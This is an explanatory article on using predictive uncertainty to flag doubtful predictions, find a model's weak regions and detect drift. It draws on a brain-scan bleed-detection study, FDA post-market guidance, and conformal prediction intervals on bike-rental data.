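# Predictive uncertainty as a reliability tool: finding a model's weak regions and detecting its decline as data drift

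## What predictive uncertainty is and what it is asked to do

Predictive uncertainty is a number or range that accompanies a model's prediction and expresses how uncertain that prediction is. A model here is a program that has learned from past examples to predict an outcome from a set of inputs, such as a diagnosis from a brain scan or tomorrow's bicycle rentals from the weather forecast. Many models already output a probability, and engineers have several ways of adding a measure of uncertainty to those that do not. The familiar use is to flag individual doubtful cases so that a doctor or loan officer can take a second look. Researchers have also tried to use it to find the kinds of input that a model handles badly and to detect when a model in service is getting worse.

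A model's decline is hardest to notice when the true outcomes arrive late. For example, a bank may use a model to estimate a loan applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and payment history. In the Basel Framework, the banking standards that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes, this probability covers the next year for loans to companies, and a BIS disclosure rule matches defaulted loans with claims "past due for more than 90 days". The bank can therefore confirm a prediction of "no default" only after the year is over. The wait is longer in consumer credit, where *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts it at 12 to 36 months. If the model begins to fail in March, how would the bank find out before the following spring?

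The normal check is to compare the model's outputs with what really happened, which the bank cannot yet do for recent loans. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a non-binding text that three US bank regulators issued together in April, calls this check outcomes analysis. In machine learning, the correct answer for an input is called its label, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the interval between a decision and its label the blind period. During that period the bank has the inputs, the model's outputs, and whatever uncertainty comes with them. Whether that uncertainty works as an early warning is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on where the uncertainty comes from and what in the world has changed.

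### Calibration, chance and ignorance

Accuracy measures a model's average performance, whereas predictive uncertainty applies to a single prediction. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable her own test result is and is little reassured by the test's reliability in general.

Checking whether predicted probabilities are right takes many cases. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% come true. Calibration is useful but not sufficient. If one borrower in ten defaults, a model that gives every applicant a 10% chance of default is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good applicant from a bad one. A model can also rank its predictions correctly, with the least reliable at the bottom, while all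 its probabilities are too high. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) point out in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* that the usual calibration methods only rescale the scores. These methods therefore don't fix a bad ranking, and a wrong prediction that scored above a right one before calibration still does so afterwards.

Uncertainty also has different causes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would put both at fifty-fifty. Earlier tosses don't help predict the next one, but a dictionary would show that "kichwa" means head. Aleatoric uncertainty, as in the coin toss, comes from noise in the outcome itself, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and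 more training data can reduce it.

A model can predict the same 30% chance of default for two loan applicants based on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one is a shop assistant, and the bank has made thousands of loans to similar shop assistants, three in ten of which defaulted. The other is a harbour pilot newly arrived from abroad, and the bank has lent to only four such people. A few more loans to people like the pilot would teach the bank much about the pilot's risk, while a few more to shop assistants would change its estimate very little.

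### Where the number comes from

A classifier, a model that picks among categories, normally outputs a probability for each class, and the simplest measure of uncertainty is one minus the largest of them. This measure takes almost no extra computation and works better than its reputation suggests. In the benchmark included with the software package *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) let image classifiers skip the pictures with the highest uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest. A single ordinary network was highly competitive with methods designed to estimate uncertainty. However, a single network provides no second set of predictions to compare with its own, and it can be confident when it is wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image network misread as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with probabilities of 83% and 88%. This overconfidence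 tends to be a bigger problem on data unlike the training data.

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, for instance one network design trained from several random starting points. Their average serves as the prediction and their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Each added model requires more computation for training, so ensembles of large networks usually stop at five to ten. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call such a small ensemble a rather coarse approximation to the full range of models that the data would allow.

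Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Engineers normally disable it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, pass the same input through the network perhaps thirty times, and treat the thirty slightly different outputs as if they came from thirty models.

When the outcome is a quantity, such as a price or a number of rentals, uncertainty can be expressed as a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. Some methods, such as split conformal prediction, guarantee coverage on average, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish this average guarantee from the much stronger guarantee of coverage for every individual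 input. Average coverage can be high even when coverage for one group is low. For example, if intervals cover the true value for 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed applicants, and one applicant in five is self-employed, overall coverage is 90%.

### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty in two

With an ensemble it looks possible to measure noise and ignorance separately. The usual method starts from entropy, which measures how undecided a probability is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p,

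H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This equals 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Now let an ensemble have M members that output the probabilities p₁ to p_M for the same input, and let p̄ be their average. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) · [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the mean entropy of the members' predictions, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member to trust. The second term, I, is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member, and it represents epistemic uncertainty. It equals the average divergence of the members' predictions from their mean, so it is zero when all the predictions are the same.

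Suppose every member gives an applicant a 0.5 chance of default. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so none of the total comes from disagreement, as with the coin toss. Now suppose half the members give a second applicant a 0.99 chance of default and the other half give 0.01. The average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each member's entropy is only about 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits come from disagreement. A loan officer who saw only the averaged probability could not tell these two applicants apart.

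The equation is an identity, but researchers dispute whether its two terms are correctly named. Wimmer and colleagues consider an ensemble whose outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the conventional picture of knowing nothing. The total is again 1 bit, of which mean entropy is about 0.72 and disagreement only 0.28. If the members instead split evenly between exactly 0 and exactly 1, disagreement is the full 1 bit. Disagreement, the supposed measure of ignorance, is therefore more than three times as high when training has ruled out every possibility but two.

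Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper on rethinking uncertainty for chatbots, use the same two-way split to show how much definitions of epistemic uncertainty differ. Researchers who equate it with disagreement find it maximal in this case. Those who count the models that are still plausible find it close to zero, and those who measure distance from the training data need to know what those data were before they can answer.

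The word "reducible" is also ambiguous, because uncertainty may be reducible by more data, a better model or new inputs. A straight line cannot fit a curved relation however much data arrive, but a more flexible model can. Kirchhof and colleagues report that some authors classify the resulting error as aleatoric, because more data cannot remove it, and others as epistemic, because a better model can. Adding an input can also explain variation that had looked like noise. For example, two applicants who look identical on the form may look quite different once the bank sees their account statements.

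Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, conclude that the field uses two words, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", for too many distinct quantities. They define uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action, so someone penalized for squared errors should measure variance, and someone scored on the logarithm of the probability should measure entropy. The reducible part is whatever would disappear with unlimited new data. They show that mutual information only estimates this part and can estimate it badly.

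A more practical worry is that ensemble members can share errors. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that bias, a systematic error in the predictions, makes the common methods overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty. For example, ten straight lines fitted to the same curve agree closely with each other, and their distance from the data is mistaken for noise.

Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, where 1 would mean that both put the inputs in the same order. Correlations this high suggest that the two estimates measure the same quantity. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026), which Mucsányi co-wrote, found a milder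 problem. It took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known random functions with known noise, so that the true uncertainty of each kind could be calculated. The true quantities were also correlated, at 0.42 on average under the definition that most methods aim for. Compared with that, nearly all of the 17 methods tested mixed the two only slightly more than they should, and a few mixed them less. Under a stricter definition, which also counts the error of the deployed model itself, every method mixed them too much. The methods also varied widely in how well they tracked the true values, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric.

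Better network design may help separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes networks that learn the two parts along separate paths, one from prediction errors and the other from persistent ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this substantially lowered the correlation between the parts without worsening the predictions. The method requires training data that shows the ambiguity, such as several people's answers to the same question, whereas a loan has only one outcome.

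Total uncertainty is therefore better supported than either of its parts. Strong disagreement among the members is a reasonable sign of missing data, but weak disagreement is poor evidence that nothing is missing, since the members may share a mistake. Theory favours the epistemic part most clearly for choosing which new examples to label, yet even there Hofman and colleagues found that total uncertainty did consistently better on tabular data and at least as well on small images.

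### What can change after deployment

A model learns from pairs of inputs X and outcomes Y, and P(X,Y) denotes how often each pair occurs. Any difference between the data behind a model and the data it now meets is a distribution shift, and a shift that develops over time is drift. Probability theory allows two ways of taking P(X,Y) apart:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y).

P(X) is the mix of inputs, here the mix of applicants. P(Y|X) is the chance of each outcome for a given input, which the model tries to learn. P(Y) is the overall rate of each outcome, and P(X|Y) is the mix of applicants among defaulters or among reliable payers. The kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

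| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the loan example | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | The bank opens a branch in a university town and gets younger applicants, who are as risky as young applicants always were | Yes, in the inputs |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | The default rate doubles, but defaulters and payers each look as they did before | Partly |
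| Concept drift | P(Y\|X) | Possibly P(X) | Interest rates rise, and the same applicants default more often | Not if the inputs keep their old distribution |

The last column follows Solozobov, who calls label shift "prior probability shift". Many authors use "concept drift" for any drift, but the narrow sense in the table is more useful here because it identifies the change that is hardest to detect using uncertainty.

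Covariate shift does not necessarily make a model's predictions worse. If the model learned the risk of young applicants correctly, having more of them is not a problem, but if it saw hardly any in training, its errors may multiply. Label shift, by contrast, changes the correct probability for every applicant. If a pattern of answers is twice as common among defaulters as among payers, an applicant with that pattern has an 18% chance of default when 10% of borrowers default, and a 33% chance when 20% do. A model trained when the default rate was 10% still outputs 18% after the rate rises to 20%.

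### The argument for watching uncertainty

The case for using uncertainty as a monitor depends on four premises, each of which an experiment could disprove.

1. On data like the training data, predictions with high uncertainty are wrong more often than predictions with low uncertainty.
2. This remains true when the data shift.
3. The uncertainty is available before the labels are.
4. Uncertainty responds to the changes that harm a model, and does so more selectively than statistical tests on the inputs.

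The routine way to test the ranking on familiar data is to sort cases with known answers by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain tenth, then the next, and plot accuracy on the cases that remain. If accuracy does not rise as more cases are removed, the uncertainty score is useless for sorting. The benchmark of Hofman and colleagues runs this test over the whole range of rejection rates, meaning the share of cases removed.

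It is harder to establish whether the ranking holds after a shift, and monitoring requires more than ranking the new cases correctly among themselves. If the new predictions are worse overall, their uncertainty must also be higher overall than it was on the old data. Otherwise, average uncertainty will stay the same while accuracy falls.

An experiment by Wizgall and colleagues shows that success in detecting one shift gives little assurance that epistemic uncertainty will detect the next. They trained models on white wines and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for red ones. The score was the probability that a random red wine gets a higher uncertainty than a random white, so 0.5 is chance. Red wines differ greatly from white ones in their chemistry, and the best methods scored 0.98, no better than a plain measure of distance. When the comparison was limited to wines at matched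 distances from the training data, the best score dropped to 0.67. The two methods that had come closest to the true uncertainty in the main benchmark scored 0.53 and 0.55. The wines could still be told apart, since a classifier trained on both colours scored 0.95.

Uncertainty is available early almost by definition, since computing it takes only the input and the model. Its practical value depends on how long labels take to arrive. A warning that needs two months of data to become distinct may come too late to be of much use in fraud detection, where Solozobov gives a label delay of 30 to 180 days, but it would still be very early for a three-year loan.

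The claim that uncertainty is selective matters because the obvious alternative, monitoring the inputs, produces many false alarms, or warnings about a model that has not become worse. A bank can compare this month's applicants with last year's without using the model. It usually does so with the population stability index, which measures how far the histogram of a variable has moved, with 0.2 as the customary threshold for alarm. But inputs are always changing. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues in which every test for changed inputs was highly significant and none of the changes mattered to operations. A false alarm leads to an investigation or needless retraining, and staff who receive too many stop reading the warnings. Uncertainty might do better because it depends on how the model uses the inputs, so a change in a variable that the model barely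 uses should barely affect it. This dependence on the model is a weakness under pure concept drift, because a fixed model gives the same inputs the same uncertainty even when the outcomes have changed.

The uses of uncertainty depend on these premises to different degrees, and managing the risk of single decisions depends on them least. The bank sends its most uncertain applications to a loan officer and lets the model handle the rest. This requires a sound ranking, and also sound calibration if the bank wants to weigh the probability of an error against its cost. The ranking must also hold under shift, because unusual applicants do turn up. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) gives the loan applicant unlike anyone in the training data as its example of a risk that no test before deployment can exclude. Selectivity hardly matters for this use, because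 nobody is judging the model as a whole.

Locating weak regions means finding describable parts of the input space, such as self-employed applicants under thirty, where errors or uncertainty are well above the model's average. The ranking can be rough for individual cases as long as it puts groups in the right order, and the owner can check the result against labels before deployment. Choosing a remedy is harder. The disputed split matters here because a bank that mistakes noise for a lack of training data will pay for data that don't improve the model. Lahoti and colleagues recommend that the system abstain and leave the case to a person where the outcome is noisy, that the owner collect more data where training data are sparse, and that the owner build a better model where the current one is too simple for the pattern.

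Detecting decline after deployment requires all four premises to hold. The monitor will miss mounting losses if the ranking fails on the new data, and it will raise an alarm whenever the bank gains a new kind of customer if selectivity fails. The bank also has to decide whether to trust the monitor a year before the labels that would settle the question arrive.

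## Brain scans: flagging single predictions for review

Commercial software can now look for bleeding inside the skull on computed tomography (CT) scans of the head. The hospital usually gets only a yes or no for each scan, with no access to the network inside the product, so it cannot use Monte Carlo dropout or train further copies. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure of uncertainty that works without this access. Its Ensembled Monitoring Model runs five other networks on the same scan and uses the share that agree with the product's answer as the confidence in that answer.

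### From agreement to a flag

The Stanford University team tested the method on a product that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for sale. They trained each of the five networks separately on 18,370 head scans from a 2019 public contest. The networks have different designs but do the same task, and each answers yes or no. The agreement score is the percentage of networks whose answer matches the product's, so it has only six possible values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The score cannot separate noise from ignorance, because the networks can disagree as easily on a scan that is close to a toss-up for all of them as on one about which they have learned different things.

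The score places each answer in one of three groups: increased, similar or decreased confidence. Confidence is increased if all five networks agree with the product's answer. It is decreased if two or fewer agree when the product reports a bleed, or if none agrees when it reports no bleed. All other answers get similar confidence, meaning they are about as reliable as the product's average answer. For scans with decreased confidence, the team suggests that the radiologist disregard the product's answer and read the scan as usual.

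Fang and colleagues chose the cut-offs with radiologists' advice, so that the product's accuracy would be significantly above average in the top group and significantly below average in the bottom one. Most head scans show no bleeding, so "no bleed" is usually right even when a few networks disagree. When the team tried flagging negative answers at 40% agreement or less, needless reviews increased. However, the stricter cut-off makes a missed bleed, the more dangerous error, harder to flag than a false report of one.

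### What disagreement caught and what it missed

The test set held 2,919 scans from the team's own institution, and 1,315 of them showed bleeding. The paper's counts add up to 1,315 if "positive" and "negative" refer to the product's answer, as they do here.

| Product's answer | Networks | Product right | Product wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All five agree | 632 | 21 | 3.2% |
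| Bleed | At least one disagrees | 151 | 39 | 20.5% |
| No bleed | All five agree | 847 | 117 | 12.1% |
| No bleed | At least one disagrees | 697 | 415 | 37.3% |
| Either | All five agree | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| Either | At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

An error was therefore four times as likely when at least one network disagreed, and 77% of the product's 592 errors occurred in these cases. By this test, the score ranks predictions well. When all the networks agreed and the answer was correct, the scan usually showed an obvious bleed or a clearly normal brain. The networks typically disagreed on faint bleeds, and on calcifications and tumours that look like blood on a scan. In a subset of 281 scans that radiologists had annotated in detail, the volume of blood was the main factor in whether the networks all agreed on scans with a bleed.

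The 138 errors with full agreement are the most worrying, and 117 of them were missed bleeds. They mostly involved extremely faint bleeding or features that closely mimic it, which both the product and all five networks misread. An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members don't all make it. If each network missed 40% of bleeds, about the product's own rate, independently of the other networks and the product, all five would miss a given bleed about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). In fact, the five networks unanimously missed 22% of the bleeds that the product had missed. Networks that learn from the same scans tend to fail on the same faint signs. The team could not find out whether the product's maker had also used the contest data.

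Adding networks of the same kind is unlikely to fix this. The benefit levelled off at four or five networks by one of the team's two measures of error detection. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence. A hospital can at least measure the problem by checking a random sample of unflagged scans. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar audit for British hospitals, in which radiologists would report a random selection of the X-rays that the software had classified as normal.

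### Gains and false alarms

The value of a flag depends on prevalence, here the share of scans that show a bleed. Prevalence was 45% in the test set, but in late 2024 it was 35% among the institution's inpatients and 6.5% in its emergency units. Fang and colleagues therefore resampled their scans to prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. They assumed that radiologists correct every error among the flagged scans, and they counted a flagged prediction as a false alarm if it was correct. The gain in the table is the relative increase in accuracy.

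| Prevalence | Bleed reported: accuracy gain | Bleed reported: false alarms | No bleed reported: accuracy gain | No bleed reported: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The flags help most when the product reports a bleed and prevalence is low. By the counts above, about 46% of the product's positive answers would be right at 5% prevalence, and the flags would raise this to about 63%. For negative answers at the same prevalence, the false alarms exceed the gain by more than three to one. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues accept in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), that false alarms often outweigh the improvement for negative answers at low prevalence.

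These percentages are hard to compare, however, because they appear to have different bases. The published figures fit the counts if each gain is relative to the accuracy of one kind of answer and the false alarms are a share of all scans. Numbers of scans are easier to compare. Of 10,000 scans at 5% prevalence, 500 show a bleed, and the product misses about 202 of them. The flags on negative answers send about 178 scans for review, of which 38 contain a missed bleed and 140 do not, or a little under four needless reviews for each bleed found. More than three quarters of the missed bleeds came with some disagreement, but the flags find only about a fifth of them, because a negative answer is flagged only when all five networks disagree with it.

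Reviewing the flagged scans doesn't take long. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) reports an average reading time of 8 minutes 25 seconds for a brain scan without abnormalities. At that rate, radiologists would spend about half an hour on needless reading for each missed bleed found through the flags.

If the product missed fewer bleeds, there would be more needless reviews for each bleed the flags caught. This product found only 60% of the bleeds, whereas *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026), which pooled 51 studies, found an average of 94.5% for such software. A product at that level would miss about 28 bleeds in the same 10,000 scans. If the flags still caught a fifth of them and raised the same number of false alarms, there would be about 25 needless reviews for each bleed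 caught.

### When a review is worth its cost

Setting the rate of false alarms against the gain in accuracy treats a needless review and a missed bleed as roughly equal harms. *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* (2026) argues that evaluations should instead weight errors by severity, so that misclassifying a life-threatening condition counts for more. The usual decision rule does this by comparing expected costs. If p is the probability that the model's answer is wrong, a review is worthwhile when

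p × (cost of an error) > cost of a review.

Equivalently, p must exceed the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. This rule assumes that the reviewer always corrects the error. If reviewers correct only 80% of errors, the expected benefit of a review falls by a fifth, and the threshold for p rises by a quarter.

Applying the rule requires a probability of error for each level of agreement. For the product's negative answers, the counts and the published rates give approximate values per 10,000 scans at 5% prevalence:

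| Networks that agree with "no bleed" | Scans | Missed bleeds | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5,060 | 45 | 0.9% |
| One to four | 4,110 | 120 | 2.9% |
| None | 178 | 38 | 21% |

If catching one missed bleed is worth ten reviews, the threshold is 10%, and only the scans with no agreement need a second look, as under the team's cut-off. If it is worth fifty reviews, the threshold falls to 2%, and any disagreement justifies a review. If it is worth five hundred, the threshold is 0.2%, and the radiologist should check every scan, including those with full agreement. Since a missed bleed can kill, five hundred seems closer to the truth than ten. For negative answers, the score is therefore more useful for deciding which scans a radiologist reads first or most carefully than for deciding which ones to skip.

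A ranking alone is not enough to apply the rule. The hospital has to count how often the product is wrong at each level of agreement, because 60% agreement does not mean a 60% chance that the product is right. These error rates change with prevalence. Among negative answers with full agreement, 12.1% were wrong in the test set, compared with about 0.9% at 5% prevalence. A hospital that used error rates from the inpatient wards would badly overestimate the risk in the emergency department.

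### Letting the model decide only some cases

If a mistake does little enough harm, the model can decide the cases it handles reliably and leave the rest to people. This is called selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds. The system classifies an image as malignant if the predicted probability of malignancy is at or above the upper threshold, and as benign if it is at or below the lower one. Images in between go to a doctor. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more images to doctors and is meant to reduce errors among the images the system classifies.

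A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off. The horizontal axis is coverage, the share of cases left to the model. This is different from the coverage of a prediction interval. The vertical axis is risk, the error rate among those cases. Like a plot of accuracy against rejection rate, the curve comes from removing the least confident cases step by step.

The table of negative answers gives three points on such a curve. If the hospital accepts all of them, coverage is 100% and the risk is 2.2%. If it withholds the scans on which no network agrees, coverage is 98% and the risk is 1.8%. If it accepts only the scans with full agreement, coverage falls to 54% and the risk to 0.9%. A useless score would leave the risk near 2.2% at every coverage level. The score cannot rank the scans within the full-agreement group, so no cut-off can bring the risk below 0.9%.

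A network's confidence can be a poor basis for choosing which predictions to review, even when it is well calibrated. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* (2026) describes a network that classifies brain tumours on magnetic resonance images, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of under two percentage points. It made 19 errors on 450 test cases. Nearly all its predictions, 435 of 450, had confidence above 0.9, including 15 of the errors. A hospital that reviewed the 15 predictions at or below 0.9 would find only four errors, and the error rate among the remaining predictions would be 3.4%, compared with 4.2% among all 450.

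Disagreement between separate models has also been useful outside imaging. In medical speech transcription, *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* (2026) found that about 56% of the high-risk words flagged by disagreement were real errors. The recordings were clean and had a single speaker, which makes them easier to transcribe than a conversation in a clinic.

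### Gaps in the evidence

No radiologist in the brain-scan study acted on a flag. The team calculated the gains from stored scans, assuming that every review gives the right answer, but a radiologist may also miss a bleed faint enough to mislead the software. The team also appears to have chosen its cut-offs on the same scans it used to measure the gains, which tends to inflate the results. The policy brief reports that performance differed by gender, age and racial group, and suggests that some groups were underrepresented in the training data. Using the method for another disease would require new networks and a new set of labelled scans.

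The study also did not test the method over time. Fang and colleagues propose that hospitals track the distribution of agreement by day, week or month, since a change could indicate new kinds of patients, different scanner settings or a decline in the product's performance. The policy brief goes further, presenting the method as a way to identify declining performance in real time. The study offers no evidence on how soon agreement would fall as a product declined, or how often it would fall for harmless reasons.

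A prospective test, in which researchers plan the comparison before the patients arrive, would be more conclusive. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists* is a prospective study at several centres, but it compares software working alone with radiologists who use software. To test the flags, researchers would need to show them to only some radiologists, then compare missed bleeds and reading times between the two groups.

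### What the FDA expects after approval

The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most came through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA makes that judgement at one point in time, and afterwards manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the agency. Such reporting is probably insufficient by itself, according to the study of British chest X-rays, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

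In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that goes further, recommending that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring a device's performance after it goes on sale. The plan might describe how they will detect changes in the model's performance and look for likely causes, such as a different mix of patients, a change in disease prevalence, shifted or corrupted inputs, or new habits among users. It might also cover how they will correct problems and inform users. The suggested components do not include a measure of confidence for each case.

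The guidance is not binding, and most products would face fewer demands under the draft than this list suggests. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) submission unless the rules for that type of device require one. It can require a plan as a condition of approval for the high-risk devices that need full premarket approval. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the guidance was still a draft and that the agency had made finalizing it a top priority for the next twelve months.

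The FDA's *Request For Public Comment*, open until December 2025, sought drift-detection methods that hospitals already use at scale. It noted that the usual tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing clinical conditions. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the endoscope maker Olympus, which wanted the agency to rely on the quality-management rules that manufacturers already follow. Congress has ordered the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance after deployment. In August 2026, the FDA asked for views on monitoring devices that use generative AI.

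Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider making monitoring tools a condition of deployment, and suggest that the American College of Radiology include real-time monitoring in its accreditation of hospitals' AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes current monitoring of radiology software as largely manual and reactive, with hospitals often relying on informal feedback from users, audits of past cases and reports of harm.

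## Bike rentals and bank models: finding weak regions by interval width

The flags on brain scans apply to one patient at a time. A bank that checks a model before using it also wants to know which kinds of input make the predictions unreliable, so that it can repair the model or limit its use. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes a reliability test for this purpose, which puts a prediction interval around each prediction and then looks for what the inputs with wide intervals have in common. PiML, a free Python toolbox whose developers worked in the model-risk department of the US bank Wells Fargo, includes a version of the test. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Validation* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that multiple banks have adopted the toolbox since its launch in May 2022.

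PiML's documentation demonstrates the test on about 17,400 hourly counts of bicycle rentals from the Capital Bikeshare system in Washington, D.C. The model predicts each count from inputs such as the hour and the weather. Rentals are easier to study than loans because the operator knows the true count as soon as the hour is over.

### Building an interval from past errors

Split conformal prediction works with any model that predicts a quantity. The user chooses α, the share of cases that the intervals may miss, and then follows four steps.

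1. Divide the labelled data at random into two parts. Train the model on one part and hold back the other, which has n cases and is called the calibration set.
2. Score each calibration case by the size of the model's error. The simplest score is the absolute residual |y − f(x)|, the distance between the true value y and the prediction f(x).
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this score q.
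4. For a new input x, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 19 calibration hours and α = 0.1, (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest error, or the second largest. If the two largest errors are 62 and 140 bikes, q is 62, and a prediction of 210 rentals gets an interval from 148 to 272.

The calibration cases must be new to the model. Candes (2020) points out that errors on the training data are much smaller than errors on new data, especially for neural networks, so intervals based on training errors would be too narrow. A 90% interval also needs at least nine calibration cases. With only eight and α = 0.1, the rule's cutoff would be the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so only an infinitely wide interval keeps the guarantee.

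### Why the intervals reach their target

The guarantee depends on the cases being exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though they aren't independent, since anyone who has seen all but one of them knows the last.

Now let S₁ to S₁₉ be the scores of the 19 calibration cases, and let S₂₀ be the score of a new case, which nobody can compute until its true value arrives. The model learned from other data, so it treats all 20 cases alike, and the 20 scores are exchangeable too. Leaving ties aside, S₂₀ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval contains the true value exactly when S₂₀ is no larger than q, the 18th smallest of the other 19 scores. That happens exactly when S₂₀ is among the 18 smallest of all 20, which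 has a probability of 18/20, or 0.9. For any n and α with k no larger than n, the same argument gives

P(interval contains Y) = k / (n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only raise the coverage. Candes credits the theorem to Papadopoulos, Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman in 2002.

The proof doesn't assume that the model is accurate. A model that predicts 200 rentals for every hour of the year also gets 90% coverage, but its intervals are very wide.

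The probability in the theorem is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. A user has only one calibration set, and a small one can be unrepresentative. With 19 calibration cases, there is about one chance in twelve that the intervals will cover fewer than 80% of new cases. With 999, coverage will nearly always be between 87% and 93%.

### Making the width vary

With absolute residuals, every interval has the same width, 2q. *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (2026) describes such intervals as agnostic to differences in uncertainty between inputs. A prediction for 4 a.m. on a Tuesday gets the same margin of 62 bikes as one for the evening rush, so the width cannot locate a weak region.

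To illustrate the drawback, suppose half of all hours are quiet and half are busy. The model's errors follow a bell curve in both, with a standard deviation of 20 bikes in quiet hours and 100 in busy ones.

| Hours | Fixed margin | Coverage | Margin scaled to typical error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | ±128 | about 100% | ±33 | 90% |
| Busy | ±128 | 80% | ±164 | 90% |
| All | ±128 | 90% | ±99 on average | 90% |

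The fixed margin is much too wide at night and too narrow when it matters. The scaled margin is the right width in both halves and narrower on average.

To scale the margins, an engineer trains a second model, s(x), to estimate how large the error usually is for an input like x. The score becomes |y − f(x)| / s(x), and the interval runs from f(x) − q·s(x) to f(x) + q·s(x). The proof still holds because it works for any score that the engineer fixes before looking at the calibration set.

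The choice of s(x) determines what a wide interval means. If the second model learns from past errors, intervals will be wide where outcomes are noisy or the main model fits badly. DEEL's *Theory overview*, a research project's software documentation, describes another version whose weights depend on leverage, a measure of how unusual an input is compared with the training inputs. Those intervals can widen for an unusual input even if errors on similar inputs have been small.

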